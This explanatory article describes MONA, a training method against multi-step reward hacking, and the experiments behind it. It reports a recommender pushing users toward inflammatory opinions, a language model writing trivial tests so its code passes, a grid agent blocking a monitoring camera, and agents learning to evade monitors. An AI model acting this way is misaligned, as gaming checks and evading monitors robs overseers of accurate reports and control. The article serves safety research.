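In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a precise way to ask whether an agent gains by controlling something. They represent a decision problem as a **causal influence diagram**, which has points for the agent's decision, the utility (the quantity the agent should maximise) and other relevant variables, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

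In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. Suppose the best policy shows inflammatory posts and gets 8 clicks per visit. Now imagine that the user sees the same posts but has the calmer opinions that neutral posts would have produced, and that this gives only 6 clicks. The other 2 clicks depend on the change in opinions, so the recommender has an **instrumental control incentive** on them. In general, there is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

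$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

Here $U$ is the utility, $o$ is what the agent observes, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the agent had made some other decision $d$. The left side changes $X$ to that value but keeps the agent's actual decision. The definition excludes side effects. If the posts changed people's opinions but opinions had no effect on clicks, there would be no control incentive, however much opinions changed.

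Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Such a path makes an incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on the specific probabilities and utilities, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the same kind of test to a formal definition of what an agent intends.

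Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. Changing those opinions would then have no effect on the reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe this method as a special case of MONA that omits the environment's reward.

Their main theorem applies the path test to a single action in a long task.

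| Does the diagram allow a control incentive on... | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| the state that the action directly produces? | Yes | Yes |
| the reward at this step? | Yes | Yes |
| the overseer's approval at this step? | Not used | Yes |
| later states? | Yes | No |
| later rewards? | Yes | No |

The proof follows the arrows from the action to the next state, then to the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. In ordinary training, each of these states leads to a reward that counts towards the utility, so the arrows connect the action to the utility through all of them. In MONA, only the current reward and approval count, and nothing that happens later can affect them.

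The third row means that an agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but not by preparing to fool the overseer three steps later.

The theorem concerns the objective for a single decision, so it applies to a training procedure only if nothing else in that procedure rewards later results. For example, when Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, it selected learners that sacrificed immediate reward, even though each one was trained to maximise only immediate reward.

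### Tests that are too easy to pass

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote both a program and the tests for judging it. Farquhar and colleagues meant this to represent work that people can't fully check, so that they rely partly on the system's own evaluation. Each episode had two steps:

1. The model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored them from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check how much of the problem they covered.
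2. The model wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

The tests' score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also gave the tests credit for the program's later reward.

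With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. If the problem was to count certain items in a list, a test might use an empty list and expect the answer 0. A program that always returns 0 passes that test. This model got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on thorough tests that it hadn't written. The MONA model also wrote better tests.

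Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, questioned why MONA worked here. Suppose a program would pass 60% of a set of thorough tests and all of a set of trivial ones, and both sets are entirely correct. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training gives the thorough tests a return of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA gives both sets 0.1, so it removes the incentive to write trivial tests without adding one to write thorough tests.

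Lindner gave two reasons why the model didn't learn to write trivial tests under MONA. It didn't usually write them to begin with, and MONA gave it no incentive to start. The model that scored the tests also probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Lindner thinks this makes it a fair stand-in for a person, who would find ten nearly identical tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so we can't tell how much of the result depended on this scoring bias.

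The starting model was also unusual. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They think this also subtly affected what the model tried.

### A camera that an agent can block

The second experiment used a simulated world because training language models over many steps was difficult at the time. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses only 0.2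 and gains another 1.

To set the approval, the researchers found the best policy under a corrected reward, which gave +1 for the first box and −1 for any other. They used that policy's values as the approval. Blocking the camera got no special approval because that policy would still push in only one box afterwards.

The agents in the main version calculated their actions by value iteration, and the researchers varied how many steps of reward the calculation included. With one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first only from starting positions where this took few steps, and eventually from every position.

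Random errors in the approval did less harm than Lindner had expected. They could make an agent with a very short horizon fail at the task, but agents with medium horizons, roughly 5 to 15 steps by Lindner's recollection, still did what the designers wanted. In other versions, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The harder the camera was to block, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared.

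An agent trained without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, and with that horizon it was better at avoiding the hack than an agent trained with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which short-sighted training makes the agent safer and approval makes it competent.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Ordinary training led to hacking in two of three runs, while MONA led to the desired behaviour. In another test, they used MONA to train a network that always blocked the camera, and the network stopped doing so. This is evidence that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

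The approval in these tests was unusually good, though, because it came from a policy trained on the correct reward. A designer who had that reward could train the agent on it directly. The errors the researchers added were random, which Lindner calls a fairly harmless kind of mistake. A real overseer might make the same mistake every time, and sometimes approve the first step of a hack.

A third experiment tested whether a language model would base decisions on information its designers had ruled out. As in the earlier experiments, it did so after ordinary training but not after training with MONA.

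### Why approval has to be a forecast

If the overseer waited until the end of the task and then approved each action according to the rewards that followed it, the MONA total would equal the ordinary return. The agent would then learn the same hacks as before. Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist that the overseer must base approval on how good an action seems, without checking what it leads to.

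The researchers describe a range of ways for the overseer to decide which actions to approve. At the safest end, the overseer considers how it would finish the task itself and approves actions that would help it. This is restrictive because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. A less strict overseer estimates how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, so it only needs to see why the action helps. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. An even less strict overseer simulates the rest of the task and approves actions that lead to a good result. With a perfect simulator, this creates much the same incentives as ordinary training.

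The third experiment tested one of the riskier options for approval. A frozen copy of the model finished the task from the point the agent had reached, and the reward the copy earned served as the approval. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its future self, but it quickly learned to influence the frozen copy instead, and the information the designers had ruled out affected the decisions again.

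*CollabLLM* and *Iterative Policy Optimization* score single replies by what happens later in simulated or recorded conversations, so training on these scores doesn't give the protection that MONA is meant to give.

If an overseer predicts later outcomes well enough, training on its approval can have the same effect as training on the outcomes themselves. Suppose the overseer used a prediction market, in which people bet on how much reward the agent will end up with. Traders who noticed a hack would bet on a high reward, even if the designers would not want the hack. In the three-action example, the forecast for tampering would rise from 9 to 900, and the MONA agent would tamper.

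Filan pointed out that an overseer's knowledge is therefore most dangerous when it is partial, so that the overseer foresees the high reward but not the bad way it comes about. An overseer that foresees nothing gives the hack no extra approval, and one that fully understands the hack disapproves of it. Partial knowledge might arise if an agent handed its task to another program, or to a company, known to get results by methods the overseer couldn't follow. Lindner agreed that the prediction market could fail like this, but thought that people who can predict a result that well would usually notice how it came about.

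The overseer can still put a lot of effort into its forecast. It can ask the agent to explain its plan, although this gives the agent more scope to mislead it. It can also commission a research project on the likely consequences. Such work can take a long time without delaying the agent in use, because the agent needs approval only in training. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*, one of them recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This should prevent many simple errors without revealing how the task turns out.

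### Learning the approval from examples

In practice, the approval would often come from a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the camera environment. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the DeepMind team's released results, without repeating the full neural-network training. The last row of the table shows Heath's best run with learned approval.

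| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath computed the learned approval from two simple classifiers trained on examples of actions. One predicted whether the agent would go on to do the task properly, and the other whether it would go on to hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

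The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that the approval may have been too poor to teach any coherent behaviour. The runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back.

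Another problem is that one of the classifiers learned from examples of hacking, so somebody had to know which examples were hacks. MONA, however, is meant for cases in which the overseer can't recognise the hack.

### What MONA gives up and leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first and later proved to be brilliant.

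Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and the commentators seemed to grasp some of its point once they had seen it. An overseer only has to recognise a good move, which is easier than finding one. Lindner made the same argument about research, where a supervisor can often tell that a student's proposal is excellent even if they couldn't have come up with it. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far the program surpassed the amateur.

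Reward hacking within a single step also remains possible. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each of its test inputs and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs was meant to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such tricks are usually easier to find and correct because each happens within a single step. Designers can also choose the size of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. For example, an agent that would normally work for a day before anyone judged the result might instead have its approach judged after an hour.

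MONA also has no direct effect on aims that a model acquired elsewhere, such as in earlier training. Such a model might work out that an action now would commit its later selves to its own plan. Filan put a related argument to Lindner, from Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). If the overseer judges an action by imagining its results, an agent that plans ahead can choose actions whose imagined results look good. Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it because the objective doesn't reward the intermediate steps towards it. The theorem on control incentives doesn't establish this claim about what training tends to find.

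The researchers also looked for a general guarantee but found none that satisfied them. One obstacle is that a longer horizon doesn't always bring an agent closer to the best long-term policy. Suppose one path gives successive rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second, for a total of −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead chooses the first again. Similarly, the opening move of a long hack might earn a high immediate reward, so that a short-sighted agent makes it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks.

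In 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of the time. They saw little serious reward hacking, and thought developers could still detect most of it and correct the reward. MONA would usually lower the measured reward, which is worth accepting only if the measure is unreliable and people can't judge the agent's steps well enough to make up for it. The researchers expected these conditions to become more common as systems grew more capable.

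They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. In response, developers might add a monitor and penalise the agent whenever the monitor detects bad behaviour. With ordinary training, the agent may then learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.
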